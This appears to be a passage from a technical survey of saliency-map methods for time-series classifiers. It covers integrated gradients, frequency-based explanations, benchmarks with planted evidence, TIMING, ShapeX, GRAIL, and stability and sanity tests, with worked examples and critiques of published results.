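Using a second generator would help rule out effects specific to the first. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which removes objects from scenes to see how AI models' descriptions change, repeated its test with a generator of a different design. Its main result held, even though the second generator left visible flaws in some images.

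To support a claim about a saliency method, testing many photographs matters more than testing many fills, because 64 fills of one photograph can establish only what happens in that photograph. With 100 photographs, the standard error of the proportion that change class is at most 5 percentage points.

For the broccoli photograph, the tester would rebuild each highlighted region separately and then both together, using content without broccoli. If the predicted class stays the same when either region is replaced alone but changes when both are, each map highlighted real evidence but missed the alternative. If the class stays the same in all three tests, neither region was necessary, even in combination. If the class changes when one region is replaced but not when the other is, the map that highlighted the necessary region is the better guide to the prediction.

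## Importance scores on time series and where they fail

The methods described so far accept any table of numbers, so researchers have applied most of them to time series with little change. But the resulting maps are harder to interpret and check than those for images.

### How signals differ from images

Balestra and colleagues question the quality of explanations that treat a window of signal as an image, because order matters along the time axis but usually not across channels. Neighbouring time steps also carry nearly the same information. Removing one reading from an electrocardiogram (ECG) therefore barely affects a classifier, so single time steps get small scores.

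The usual baseline of zero can also produce misleading scores. Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, point out that people often rescale each series to have a mean of zero, so zero no longer means "nothing happening". Suppose an appliance draws 1,000 watts for 10 time steps and no power for the other 90. After rescaling to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, the idle steps have the value −0.33 and the active ones 3. A method with a zero baseline can therefore give nonzero scores to the idle steps. Rezaei and Liu found such artefacts in saliency maps of electricity use and removed them by shifting each series so that its minimum was zero.

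People are also worse at spotting a bad map for a time series than for an image. Most people can see whether a heatmap falls on the dog in a photograph, but few can tell which of 3,000 brainwave readings should matter. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) note in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* that maps of long sequences can become daunting to read. Löffler and colleagues write that different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same signal. Automatic tests of these maps come mostly from other fields. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026) counts 52 evaluation metrics in existing software, of which 44 work on time series but only two were designed for them.

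### When the evidence is a frequency

Suppose a recording of 100 time steps contains a sine wave that starts at a random point in its cycle. The wave repeats every 20 steps in one class and every 10 in the other. No single value helps to tell the classes apart, because each time step has the same distribution of values in both. The classes differ only in how the values relate to each other:

xₜ₋₁ + xₜ₊₁ = 2cos(ω) · xₜ

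Here ω is 2π divided by the period, so the factor 2cos(ω) is 1.90 for the slower wave and 1.62 for the faster one. Any three consecutive values are enough to identify the class, as long as the middle one isn't zero, so no particular stretch of the series is necessary.

A saliency map still has to give each time step a score. Take a classifier whose class score is the strength of the 20-step wave:

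f(x) = (Σ xₜ cos ωt)² + (Σ xₜ sin ωt)²

For a wave of height 1, the class score f is 2,500, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives time step t a score of 50xₜ². Each crest and trough scores 50, or 2% of the total, and each point where the wave crosses zero scores nothing, although the spacing of the crossings indicates the frequency just as well as the spacing of the crests. If the recording starts five steps later, the crests move to where the crossings were, and the highest and lowest scores change places. The map is exact and satisfies completeness, but it varies with the recording's start time, which has no effect on the class score.

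Filling each removed value from its neighbours, as the generative methods do, would not help. The neighbours determine the missing value exactly, so every time step would score zero.

Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series Data*, tested this problem on simulated signals. They call properties such as frequency "latent features" because no individual time step contains them. Their longer study, *What about the Latent Space?* (2023), has four experiments in which the class depends on whether a short pattern is present, and six in which it depends on the frequency, phase (the starting point in the cycle) or amplitude of a signal made of one or more sine waves. They applied integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and a version of SHAP to several networks, and found that the maps were not interpretable when the class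 depended on a latent feature.

Some of the networks had not learned the task, so their maps are weak evidence about the saliency methods. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a signal one step at a time, had an accuracy of 51.6% in the phase experiments, about the same as guessing. The convolutional networks provide better evidence because their accuracies were at least 96% for frequency, phase and amplitude.

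One remedy is to score frequencies instead of time steps. Rezaei and Liu do this without retraining the classifier. If F converts a signal to frequencies and F⁻¹ converts it back, they explain the function

M′(z) = M(F⁻¹(z))

where M is the original classifier and z = F(x). M′ gives the same output for z as M gives for x, so any existing saliency method can score the entries of z. In the sine example, the whole score goes to the 20-step wave, wherever the recording starts. For FordA, a set of engine-sensor recordings, the map over time was complicated, while the map over frequencies had only a few large scores.

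Other methods work on the same principle. *FreqRISE* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) randomly masks frequencies, much as RISE masks pixels. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) extends integrated gradients to any reversible, differentiable transformation, including one that separates a trend from seasonal cycles.

However, the choice of representation becomes another setting. A single abnormal heartbeat is brief but spreads over many frequencies, so a frequency map would hide it. Rezaei and Liu suggest choosing the representation that gives the sparsest map. A sparser map is easier to read but not necessarily more faithful.

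### A benchmark with known answers

People can't easily judge importance maps for time series, so Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, created signals with evidence in known places. Each sample is a table of 50 channels by 50 time steps, filled with random noise or artificial signals. In most of the datasets, they added 1 to a chosen block of cells for one class and subtracted 1 from it for the other. The block could be large or small, stay in place or move, and cover a few time steps or a few channels. They combined ten layouts with seven kinds of background to make 70 datasets. They also used images of handwritten digits, treating one axis as time.

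They compared ten saliency methods, including the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, occlusion and permutation, with a random control. The networks were an LSTM, a variant of it described below, a transformer and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), whose filters slide along the time axis and combine all channels. They reported results only for networks that classified more than 95% of samples correctly.

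To test a map, Ismail and colleagues removed the cells that together held a given share of the total saliency, such as 10% or 20%. They replaced them with new values drawn from the original background process, which they knew because they had generated the data. This avoids most of the out-of-distribution problem. They then measured two quantities:

- **Precision:** of the saliency on the selected cells, the share that falls on informative cells.
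- **Recall:** of the saliency on all informative cells, the share that falls on selected cells.

Recall on this benchmark is weighted by saliency, so missing an informative cell with a score of zero doesn't lower it. If a map gives half of the informative cells a score of exactly zero and selects the rest, its recall is 1, even though it missed half the evidence.

The methods often identified the right time steps but not the right channels. At an informative time step, they tended to score nearly every channel highly, so recall across channels was very high and precision very low. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of saliency method, and for the LSTM, masking by saliency had almost the same effect as masking at random. A steep fall in accuracy after masking was also a poor guide to how well a method identified the informative features, because the methods with the steepest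 falls usually had the lowest precision and recall.

Ismail and colleagues then gave the same tables to an ordinary convolutional network as images, and its maps highlighted the informative cells. Maps from a TCN also became readable when they unrolled each digit into one channel of 784 steps, but not when they used two channels of 392 steps or 28 channels of 28. They conclude that the methods fail when time and channels are mixed, but do not identify the mathematical cause. The failure may be partly because a TCN's first layer combines all the channels at each time step, so a strong response there sends gradient back to every channel. Ismail and colleagues warn against simply treating signals as images, because this can reduce the classifier's accuracy.

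Their own remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores time and channels separately:

1. Set all channels at one time step to zero, recompute the saliency map, and add up the absolute changes in its scores. The total is the time step's relevance.
2. For time steps whose relevance is above a threshold, do the same for each channel.
3. Multiply the two relevance scores to get the score of each cell.

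The table gives results for a TCN on two of the datasets. Each number is the area under a curve over different amounts of masking, and higher is better.

| Method | Precision, fixed block | Recall, fixed block | Precision, moving block | Recall, moving block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.328 | 0.457 | 0.229 | 0.394 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.300 | 0.451 | 0.247 | 0.395 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.344 | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.435 |
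| Gradient with rescaling | 0.381 | 0.471 | 0.326 | 0.456 |

Rescaling helped in every column, but the maps were still poor. The fixed block covers more than 35% of the cells, so a random map would have more than 35% of its saliency there. The rescaled map's score of 0.381 is an area under a curve, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the map was not much better than chance.

Rescaling is also slow, since a table of 50 by 50 cells requires up to 2,550 saliency maps. A faster version needs 100, because it masks each time step and each channel once. But it multiplies one score per time step by one score per channel, which cannot describe every pattern. If channel A matters only at step 10 and channel B only at step 40, both channels and both steps are relevant, so the map also highlights A at step 40 and B at step 10.

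### Vanishing saliency in recurrent networks

Recurrent networks such as the LSTM keep a summary of the signal, called the hidden state, and update it at every time step. The gradient for an early input passes back through all the later updates, each of which multiplies it by a factor. If these factors are below 1, the gradient shrinks towards zero. Ismail (2022), in *Interpretable Deep Learning for Time Series*, found that this biases the networks' saliency maps towards late time steps, regardless of where the evidence is.

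A small gradient for an early input can be correct. If the state follows hₜ = 0.9hₜ₋₁ + xₜ, the gradient of the final state with respect to the first of 50 inputs is 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.006. That input has almost no effect on the final state, so its low importance score is accurate.

The map is misleading when the network remembers the early input but its state has saturated. Consider the update

hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

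with a starting state of zero. The first input is 1, the next ten are 0, and the output is the final state, which is 0.96. If the first input were −1, the output would be −0.96, so the first input alone decides the class. But its gradient is about 0.00000002, while that of the last input is 0.08. The plain gradient map therefore highlights the last step and leaves the first one blank.

Occlusion gives the right answer here, because setting the first input to zero lowers the output from 0.96 to 0. In theory, integrated gradients also gives the first input the full 0.96. But nearly all of the rise in output happens very close to the baseline, so a sum over 100 evenly spaced points gives only about 0.03. Checking completeness would expose this error.

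Ismail's solution is to change the network to an LSTM with input-cell attention, in which each update can draw on inputs from different time steps, so every input has a direct path to the output. *What about the Latent Space?* found this network's explanations consistently reliable. The network also classified better in some of the experiments, with 95% accuracy for phase, where the plain LSTM did no better than chance. Some of the improvement in the maps may therefore come from the network having learned the right pattern. Changing the network also doesn't help explain an LSTM already in use.

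### Contributions that cancel

By 2025, researchers had developed many methods specifically for time series that usually did better in tests than older methods such as integrated gradients. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) argues that this gap was due to flaws in the tests. A common test removes all the highest-scored points at once and measures the change in the prediction. If some of these points support the prediction and others oppose it, their effects cancel.

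Suppose the class probability is a sum of contributions from four points: +0.30, −0.28, +0.05 and +0.04. If a method correctly ranks the first two as most important, removing them changes the probability by only 0.02. If another method picks the last two, removing them changes it by 0.09, so a test that scores methods by this change ranks the worse method higher.

Jang and colleagues instead remove the points one at a time, in order of absolute score, and add up the size of every change. They call this the cumulative prediction difference:

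CPD = Σₖ ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁

Here xₖ is the signal without its k highest-scored points, F gives the probabilities of all the classes, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. If we count only the one class in the example, the correct method now scores 0.30 + 0.28 = 0.58 and the other scores 0.09. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation, removes the lowest-scored points first, and for this measure a smaller total is better.

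They tested both approaches on a network that predicts in-hospital deaths from MIMIC-III records. Extrmask, ContraLSP and TimeX++ are recent methods for time series.

| Method | Predictions unchanged after removing the top 10% (lower is better) | CPD over 50 points (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Extrmask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 0.991 | 0.027 |
| Integrated gradients, ranked by absolute score | 0.974 | 0.342 |
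| Integrated gradients, ranked by signed score | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |

The two rows for integrated gradients are the best evidence for the argument. Both use the same scores, but putting the positive ones first moves the method from the middle to the top of the older test.

The new measure also has a weakness, because it counts every movement of the prediction. If removing four points in turn moves the probability up by 0.2, down by 0.2, up again and down again, the total is 0.8 although the prediction ends where it began. Such swings can come from real contributions or from erratic output on unnatural signals. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that alternating positive and negative points can inflate the measure, and say that methods should not use the signs to reorder points.

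The TIMING method changes the path used by integrated gradients. With a zero baseline, every signal on the usual path is a scaled-down copy of the original, so the relationships between time steps never change. TIMING leaves random segments of the signal at their real values and shrinks only the rest. It averages each point's gradient over the random choices in which that point shrinks. The signals on the path stay closer to real ones, and some of them disrupt the relationship between a value and those around it. Computing an explanation takes about 0.04 seconds.

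The method loses completeness, so the scores may not add up to the change in the model's output. For min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), each feature scores 0.5 if both shrink to 0 together, but 0 if the other stays at 1. If these cases are equally common, each feature gets 0.25, and the scores add up to 0.5 instead of 1.

TIMING's advantage over integrated gradients varied widely. With removed points set to zero, its cumulative prediction difference (CPD) was 1% higher on one real dataset and 110% higher on another. Replacing the points with averages instead narrowed the gap on MIMIC-III, where TIMING scored 0.177 and integrated gradients 0.172, with standard errors of 0.011.

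TIMING did less well at finding planted evidence. On one synthetic dataset, its recall was 0.434, compared with 0.851 for ContraLSP, though its CPD was higher (0.208 against 0.158). Jang and colleagues correctly argue that a network needn't use all the planted evidence, but the low recall could equally mean that TIMING misses points the network does use. These two numbers don't show which explanation is right.

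### Scoring patterns instead of time steps

If a single time step means little, a natural alternative is to score whole patterns. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SHAPEX*, use shapelets, short shapes that help to distinguish the classes, such as the sharp spike of a heartbeat. ShapeX works in two stages:

1. It learns a small set of shapelets from labelled signals. The training rewards shapelets that predict the label, match real stretches of signal and differ from each other.
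2. For a new signal, it finds the segments that match each shapelet and estimates each segment's Shapley value (its average effect on the classifier). It replaces missing segments with a straight line between their end points.

All the time steps in a segment share its evidence, so the map highlights whole shapes instead of scattered points. On an ECG dataset with marked heartbeats, ShapeX had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.723, compared with 0.660 for TimeX++ and 0.418 for integrated gradients. Huang and colleagues also removed the lowest-scored time steps from signals in 112 datasets of the standard UCR archive. On average, the classifier kept more of its performance with ShapeX's ranking than with any other.

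The ECG result depends heavily on the learned shapelets. Without the training term that makes them match real segments, it fell to 0.240, well below plain integrated gradients. Replacing the straight-line filling with zeros lowered it only to 0.709.

Huang and colleagues describe the scores as causal because they measure what happens when a segment is removed. This is reasonable as a description of how the classifier responds to that particular replacement. However, ShapeX learns its shapelets from the labels in the data, not from the classifier's behaviour. If a classifier relies on an electrical hum that matches no shapelet, the hum may never become a segment, in which case it can't receive a score. The ECG test wouldn't reveal this, since it compares the maps with the regions doctors consider important. ShapeX also only handles signals with one channel.

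*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) scores units that experts already name, such as the P wave, QRS complex (the spike) and T wave into which cardiologists divide a heartbeat. It describes each region by features such as height and width. When a feature is missing, GRAIL draws a replacement value and generates a new, plausible version of the region. It then computes Owen values, a form of Shapley value for grouped features, so that the scores of the QRS features add up to the score of the QRS complex.

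This approach can also reveal a classifier's reliance on inputs outside the signal, which a map over time steps cannot show. For a classifier that detects thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, Menadjiev and colleagues scored the patient's age and sex as well. Across 40 cases, age had a mean absolute score of 1.66, compared with 1.43 for the QRS complex, and ranked first in 62.5% of them.

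To measure faithfulness, they correlated the importance of each unit with the change in the classifier's output when that unit was removed. They removed units in two ways, with GRAIL's generator and with a conventional replacement. The table compares GRAIL with the best of 12 other methods on each dataset:

| Dataset | GRAIL, generated removal | Best other method | GRAIL, conventional removal | Best other method |
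|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic signals | 0.872 | −0.114 | −0.184 | 0.568 |
| Synthetic with extra facts | 0.921 | 0.646 | 0.219 | 0.385 |
| ECG, one channel | 0.828 | 0.662 | 0.374 | 0.517 |
| ECG with age and sex | 0.657 | 0.463 | 0.535 | 0.611 |
| FordA | 0.864 | 0.093 | 0.048 | 0.410 |
| Wafer | 0.542 | 0.113 | −0.079 | 0.335 |

GRAIL beat all the other methods on every dataset with generated removal but was never the best with conventional removal. Menadjiev and colleagues attribute its losses on synthetic signals to the test favouring methods that remove evidence the same way the test does, but the same reasoning applies to GRAIL's wins. They argue that its results on real ECGs hold up under both kinds of removal, but they base this on two similar methods, which scored 0.402 and 0.335 with conventional removal. A method that scores windows of time steps reached 0.517.

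The generator is also flawed, as Menadjiev and colleagues found that real values did not fall within its predicted ranges as often as they should, even on datasets where GRAIL seemed most faithful. GRAIL also depends on having the right regions. When it had to find them itself, its score on the one-channel ECGs with generated removal fell from 0.828 to 0.496. The full calculation takes about 18 seconds per heartbeat. A network trained to imitate it is about a thousand times faster but less faithful, scoring 0.556 against the full calculation's 0.872 in a separate ECG comparison.

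## Stability tests on time series

Balestra and colleagues designed two stability tests for explanations of time-series classifiers, one for an event's position in the input window and one for the order of the sensors. Neither position nor order should affect an explanation much. When a classifier monitors a signal in overlapping windows, the same heartbeat appears in several windows at different positions, and the order of the sensors is arbitrary.

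### Moving a recording within its window

They used five datasets of single-channel recordings: Power Demand, Wine, Italy Power Demand, Two Lead ECG and Mote Strain. They placed each recording at the start, in the middle or at the end of one channel in a frame with four channels and two-thirds more time steps than the recording, and filled the rest of the frame with random noise. They trained an LSTM, a TCN and a transformer on all three positions, so none was new to the networks.

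They then computed maps by feature permutation, feature ablation and integrated gradients. For each pair of positions, they compared how the two maps ranked the time steps of the recording itself. They also measured recall, the share of the recording's cells that were among the k highest-scored cells in the frame. The table shows the ECG results:

| Network | Method | Kendall's tau between positions | Recall, recording at the start |
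|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Permutation | 0.789 | 0.171 |
| LSTM | Ablation | 0.738 | 0.341 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 0.954 | 0.256 |
| TCN | Permutation | 0.102 | 0.256 |
| TCN | Ablation | 0.072 | 0.634 |
| TCN | Integrated gradients | 0.129 | 0.329 |
| Transformer | Permutation | 0.089 | 0.256 |
| Transformer | Ablation | 0.020 | 0.780 |
| Transformer | Integrated gradients | 0.315 | 0.244 |

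The LSTM's agreement of 0.95 may only reflect where its scores fall, since Balestra and colleagues found that they gather on the last time steps. A map that scores later time steps higher ranks the recording's steps the same way in all three positions, because their order in time doesn't change. In the earlier example of a recurrent state, hₜ = 0.9hₜ₋₁ + xₜ, each step back in time multiplies the gradient by 0.9. Moving a recording ten steps earlier multiplies all its scores by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Tau is therefore 1 for any recording, even pure noise.

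The recall figures support this explanation. The recording fills 15% of the frame, so if k equals the number of cells in the recording, a random map has a recall of 0.15. On Power Demand, the LSTM's permutation maps agreed at 0.936 but had a recall of only 0.041 when the recording was at the start. Comparing the maps of two different recordings would be a useful control. If they agreed as well as maps of the same recording, the agreement would not be evidence that the maps reflect the signal.

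A map that finds the right time steps but gives all four channels the same score would have a recall of 0.25. Many of the results are close to 0.25, which fits Balestra and colleagues' observation that the methods often found the time steps but could not separate the channels. Recall for the other two positions, the middle and the end, is less reliable. The published values for these two positions are identical in every case, which suggests an error in the tables.

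Ablation had the opposite pattern for the transformer, with the lowest tau in the table and the highest recall. It usually found the recording but ranked the time steps within it differently at each position, perhaps because tiny differences decide the order of neighbouring time steps. These maps would have been more useful than the LSTM's to a user who only wanted to know which channel mattered. Balestra and colleagues do not report the classifiers' accuracy, so some of the low agreement could also come from networks that had not learned the task well.

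### Swapping channels

In the other test, Balestra and colleagues kept the recording in the middle and swapped its channel with one containing noise. The high scores should move to the new channel and rank the time steps in the same order as before. For integrated gradients on the ECG data, tau was 0.967 for the LSTM, 0.207 for the TCN and 0.415 for the transformer.

However, they trained separate networks on the original and the swapped data, so the test mixes the effect of channel order with that of retraining, which alone can change a map considerably. For the LSTM and the TCN, retraining may explain all of the difference between the maps. Their first layers normally start with random weights drawn from the same distribution for every channel. Swapping two channels then has the same effect as drawing different starting weights, so retraining without a swap should give the same agreement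 on average.

A cleaner test would use one trained network and swap its first-layer weights to match the swapped channels. The altered network would give the same output for the swapped signal as the original network gives for the original signal, so any difference between the maps would come from the saliency method.

On the ECG data, moving the recording changed every method's ranking more than replacing the TCN or transformer with a separately trained network of the same type did. For ablation with the TCN, tau was 0.517 between two networks and 0.072 between two positions of the recording in a single network.

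### When the map should move with the signal

Balestra and colleagues compared scores at the same points in the recording, wherever it was in the frame. Comparing fixed frame positions would have penalised correct maps. If a spike at step 40 determines the class, the map should peak at step 40, but if the same spike arrives three steps later, the map should peak at step 43.

Crabbé and van der Schaar turned this into a formal test in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023). Let g be a change that does not affect the classifier's output, such as a shift in time, and let Φ(x) be the explanation of input x. There are two possible requirements:

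invariance: Φ(gx) = Φ(x)

equivariance: Φ(gx) = gΦ(x)

Invariance, where the explanation stays the same when the signal shifts, suits explanations that have no positions, such as a list of the training examples that influenced a prediction. A saliency map has the same layout as its input, so it should be equivariant, meaning that shifting the signal shifts the map by the same amount. The test score is the average similarity, over many shifts, between the map of the shifted signal and the shifted map of the original signal.

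Crabbé and van der Schaar found that saliency methods can fail this test even when the classifier itself is perfectly invariant. The cause is a baseline that would itself change if shifted. Suppose the class score is the sum of all the values in a signal, so it does not depend on their positions. The signal is 1 at step 40 and 0 elsewhere, and the baseline is an average training signal that is 0.5 at step 40 and 0 elsewhere. Integrated gradients gives step 40 a score of 0.5. If the spike moves to step 43 but the baseline stays where it is, step 43 scores 1 and step 40 scores −0.5. With a baseline of zero at every step, the score of 1 would simply move from step 40 to step 43.

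They therefore recommend a baseline that the shift leaves unchanged, such as a constant. This guarantees equivariance only for suitable methods and invariant classifiers. The networks in Balestra and colleagues' experiment were trained on all three positions, but nothing forced them to be invariant to position. Some of the low agreement for the TCN and the transformer could therefore accurately reflect how the networks behaved.

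Equivariance is also a limited requirement. The integrated gradients map of a sine wave shifts exactly with the wave, so it passes the test even though it assigns more importance to the crests than to the equally informative zero crossings.

### Changes that keep the predicted class

Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026) tested *CoLaX*, a method that extends ShapeX. Like ShapeX, it scores whole segments that match learned shapes, but it adjusts each shape's weight to the whole signal. A spike in a heartbeat, for example, may mean something different during exercise than at rest.

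They altered signals from four synthetic datasets by adding noise, shifting them by one to five time steps, or scaling their height by 0.8 to 1.2. They kept only the altered signals that the classifier still assigned to the same class. The table gives averages over the datasets and the strengths of each change:

| Change to the signal | Spearman's rho | Jaccard index of the top k |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.99 | 0.88 |
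| Scaling | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Time shift | 0.96 | 0.72 |

A Jaccard index of 0.72 means that the two maps share about 84% of their highest-scored time steps.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the lower values for shifts may reflect the new positions of the important patterns, which implies that they compared the maps without moving one of them back. Even a map that moved exactly with the signal would then score below 1. The signals have 800 time steps and the learned shapes have 100. Suppose such a map gives a score of 1 to one stretch of 100 steps and 0 to the rest. Over the shifts they used (1, 2, 3 and 5 steps), its average rho would be 0.97. If the top k steps formed a single stretch of 16, the average Jaccard index would be 0.72. The published figures are therefore compatible with maps that follow the signal almost perfectly, and realigning the maps before comparing them would test whether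 they do.

The results for noise are harder to judge because Zhang and colleagues ran this test only on CoLaX. Part of CoLaX's stability probably comes from its design. A separate network chooses the segments, and every time step in a segment gets the same score, so slight noise can alter the ranking only by changing a segment's boundaries or its total score. Like ShapeX, CoLaX may also miss features that the classifier uses, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

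A stability test should at least check that the perturbed series keeps its predicted class, because an explanation can stay plausible even when an attack makes the prediction wrong, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*. Even if the class stays the same, the classifier's confidence can change a great deal.

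### Averaging masks from one run

Some methods search for a saliency map from random starting values, so two runs on the same signal can produce different maps. *Class-Specific Explainability for Deep Time Series Classifiers* presents DEMUX, a method designed to reduce this variation. DEMUX adjusts a mask over 5,000 rounds and stores the mask whenever the masked signal keeps its predicted class. The final map is the average of the last ten or more stored masks.

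How much this helps depends on how similar the stored masks are. If each mask has variance σ² between runs and any two masks from the same run have correlation r, the average of n masks has variance

σ²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Averaging ten uncorrelated masks would cut the variance to 10% of its original value, but with a correlation of 0.9 between masks it would still be 91%. Masks from the end of one search are likely to be very similar, so averaging them removes the last fluctuations of that search but does little to reduce the differences between runs that settle on different parts of the signal. Averaging the results of several separate runs would reduce both, but would take several times as much computation.

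The experiment does not establish how well the averaging worked. The researchers computed each explanation five times, starting from a different random mask each time, and reported the standard deviation of a faithfulness score (the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve). But two maps could highlight different parts of a signal and still get the same score, for instance if either part was enough for the classifier.

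By this measure, DEMUX was also no more consistent than some older methods. For a convolutional network, the standard deviations of DEMUX and LIME both averaged 0.006 across the five datasets, and Dynamask's average (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) was slightly lower. TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for time series, was much less consistent, at 0.077. Without the stored masks, DEMUX's faithfulness score fell slightly on the one dataset where the researchers tried this, but they did not report whether the variation between runs increased.

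### Six measures and the order to use them in

Löffler and colleagues argue that no single measure is enough to choose a saliency method for a signal. They use six, and found that the scores on any one of them had little correlation with the others:

| Measure | What a good map does |
|---|---|
| Sanity | Changes when random weights replace the trained ones |
| Faithfulness | Ranks highest the time steps whose replacement most lowers the class score |
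| Inter-class sensitivity | Differs between the most likely and the least likely class |
| Robustness | Changes little under slight noise |
| Intra-class stability | Resembles the maps of other signals in the same class |
| Localisation | Falls within the stretch that people have labelled |

Löffler and colleagues use max-sensitivity to measure robustness. Their measure of intra-class stability uses dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses the time axis to line up two series before measuring the distance between them. It therefore penalises a saliency map little for following its signal to a new position. The measure also assumes that signals of one class share features in the same order, so they warn against comparing its values across datasets.

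A set of 729 experiments tested nine saliency methods, using two convolutional networks on six classification datasets and two other networks on recordings from an electric screwdriver. The dataset affected the scores far more than the choice between the two convolutional networks. No method did well on every measure. LRP, Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP were relatively robust to noise, while the plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad were not. However, Kernel SHAP gave unstable maps within a class.

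SmoothGrad's poor result is unexpected because it was much steadier than the plain gradient on photographs. Löffler and colleagues suggest that the added noise may compound. The scale of the scores is another possible cause, because their formula does not correct for it.

Fouladgar, Alirezaie and Främling (2022) met the same problem in *Metrics and Evaluations of Time Series Explanations*, where they tested SmoothGrad, LIME and integrated gradients on a network that recognises emotions from wearable sensors. They added noise to the earlier or later half of each three-second window, and also compared windows with similar training windows that had the same label. SmoothGrad was the most sensitive in every setting, but they note that this may be because its scores are larger. Dividing each map by its own overall size before comparing would remove this effect of scale.

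Löffler and colleagues recommend using the measures in a fixed order. A user should first test faithfulness and sanity, and discard any method that does badly on either. The user should then test sensitivity and robustness, and finally intra-class stability and localisation, because a stable map can look convincing even when it does not depend on the model. They also advise trying different kinds of regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, because regularisation affected how faithful the maps were.

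Löffler and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a TCN trained on FordB, a set of engine recordings. Guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM (its combination with Grad-CAM) and LRP failed the sanity check, Kernel SHAP had low faithfulness, and integrated gradients had low sensitivity to the class. That left the plain gradient and LIME, which were among the least robust methods on average, because the procedure had removed several steadier methods before it considered robustness. This is reasonable if the remaining maps are faithful, but the evidence for that is weak, because random maps had a faithfulness score of 0.57 and also passed the sanity check. They leave the high scores of random maps to future work.

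A method's stability on one kind of signal may not carry over to another. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) drew ECGs as images and tested eight methods on recordings from two visits several years apart, with different participants at each. With ECGs in its colour scheme, the measurements were highly repeatable, and each method's stability differed by at most 0.006 between the visits. LRP, which had been relatively robust in Löffler and colleagues' tests, had a median stability of only 0.006 at one visit and 0.010 at the other. The two studies used different networks, inputs and measures, so it is unclear which of these made LRP unstable.

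### Stable maps and generalisation

If a network relies on the same features under new conditions, its saliency maps and accuracy should change little. In *Measuring Robustness of Speech Recognition from MEG Signals Under Distribution Shift*, Chien, Mao and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between map similarity and accuracy in magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields. Their networks used half a second of signal from 306 channels to identify which of 39 speech sounds a person was hearing.

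The validation and test sets contained the same recordings and differed only in how they were standardised. Chien and colleagues standardised the validation set with the mean and spread of the training data, and the test set with its own. For each recording, they averaged the size of the gradient over a whole layer of the network, which gives one number per layer instead of one per time step as in an ordinary saliency map. They then correlated these numbers between the two versions of the recordings, separately for each layer and speech sound.

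Each network was tested with and without instance normalisation, which rescales every channel of every recording to a mean of zero and a variance of one. The short-time Fourier transform (STFT) network first converts the signal to frequencies. F1 is an accuracy measure that gives all 39 sounds equal weight.

| Network | Correlation of saliency | Validation F1 | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.547 | 71.95% | 47.47% |
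| Convolutional, normalised | 0.9996 | 62.75% | 60.95% |
| STFT | 0.377 | 43.62% | 15.91% |
| STFT, normalised | 0.956 | 36.89% | 25.90% |

Chien and colleagues conclude that the stability of saliency is closely associated with generalisation. The two are associated in these results, but probably because instance normalisation produces both. Standardising a channel subtracts one number and divides by another, so the validation version of a channel can be written as (x − a)/b and the test version as (x − c)/d. Instance normalisation rescales each to a mean of zero and a variance of one, which gives the same values. A network that starts with this step receives practically identical inputs, so its gradients and predictions must nearly match. The correlation of 0.9996 confirms that the normalisation works, but does not show that stable saliency would predict accuracy on new people or new recordings.

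Chien and colleagues report that, among the networks without normalisation, those with a higher correlation had better test results. This finding rests on only three networks. For one of them, which combines convolutional layers with a transformer, the test score is given as 30.70% in a table and 4.29% in the text. If the lower figure is correct, the pattern does not hold.

Stable saliency went with a smaller loss of accuracy between the two versions of the data, but not always with a higher test score. In the table, the normalised STFT network had a much higher correlation than the ordinary convolutional network (0.956 against 0.547) but a much lower test score (25.90% against 47.47%).

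## Why a stable map can still misdescribe the model

A saliency map can do well on stability tests without describing the model. This may have happened with the LSTM maps that always favoured the last time steps. Researchers can test whether a map describes the model by changing the model and checking whether the map changes too.

### Replacing the learned weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the parameter-randomisation test:

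1. Compute the saliency map of a trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random values and compute the map again.
3. Continue down through the network until no learned weights remain.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a saliency map that doesn't change when a trained network's weights are randomised can't describe what that network learned. Another version of this test randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact.

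The largest network tested was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet and then randomised in 17 steps. The plain gradient maps changed clearly, but the guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for images, lists this result as an example of "unstable results", although the problem with the guided maps was that they changed too little.

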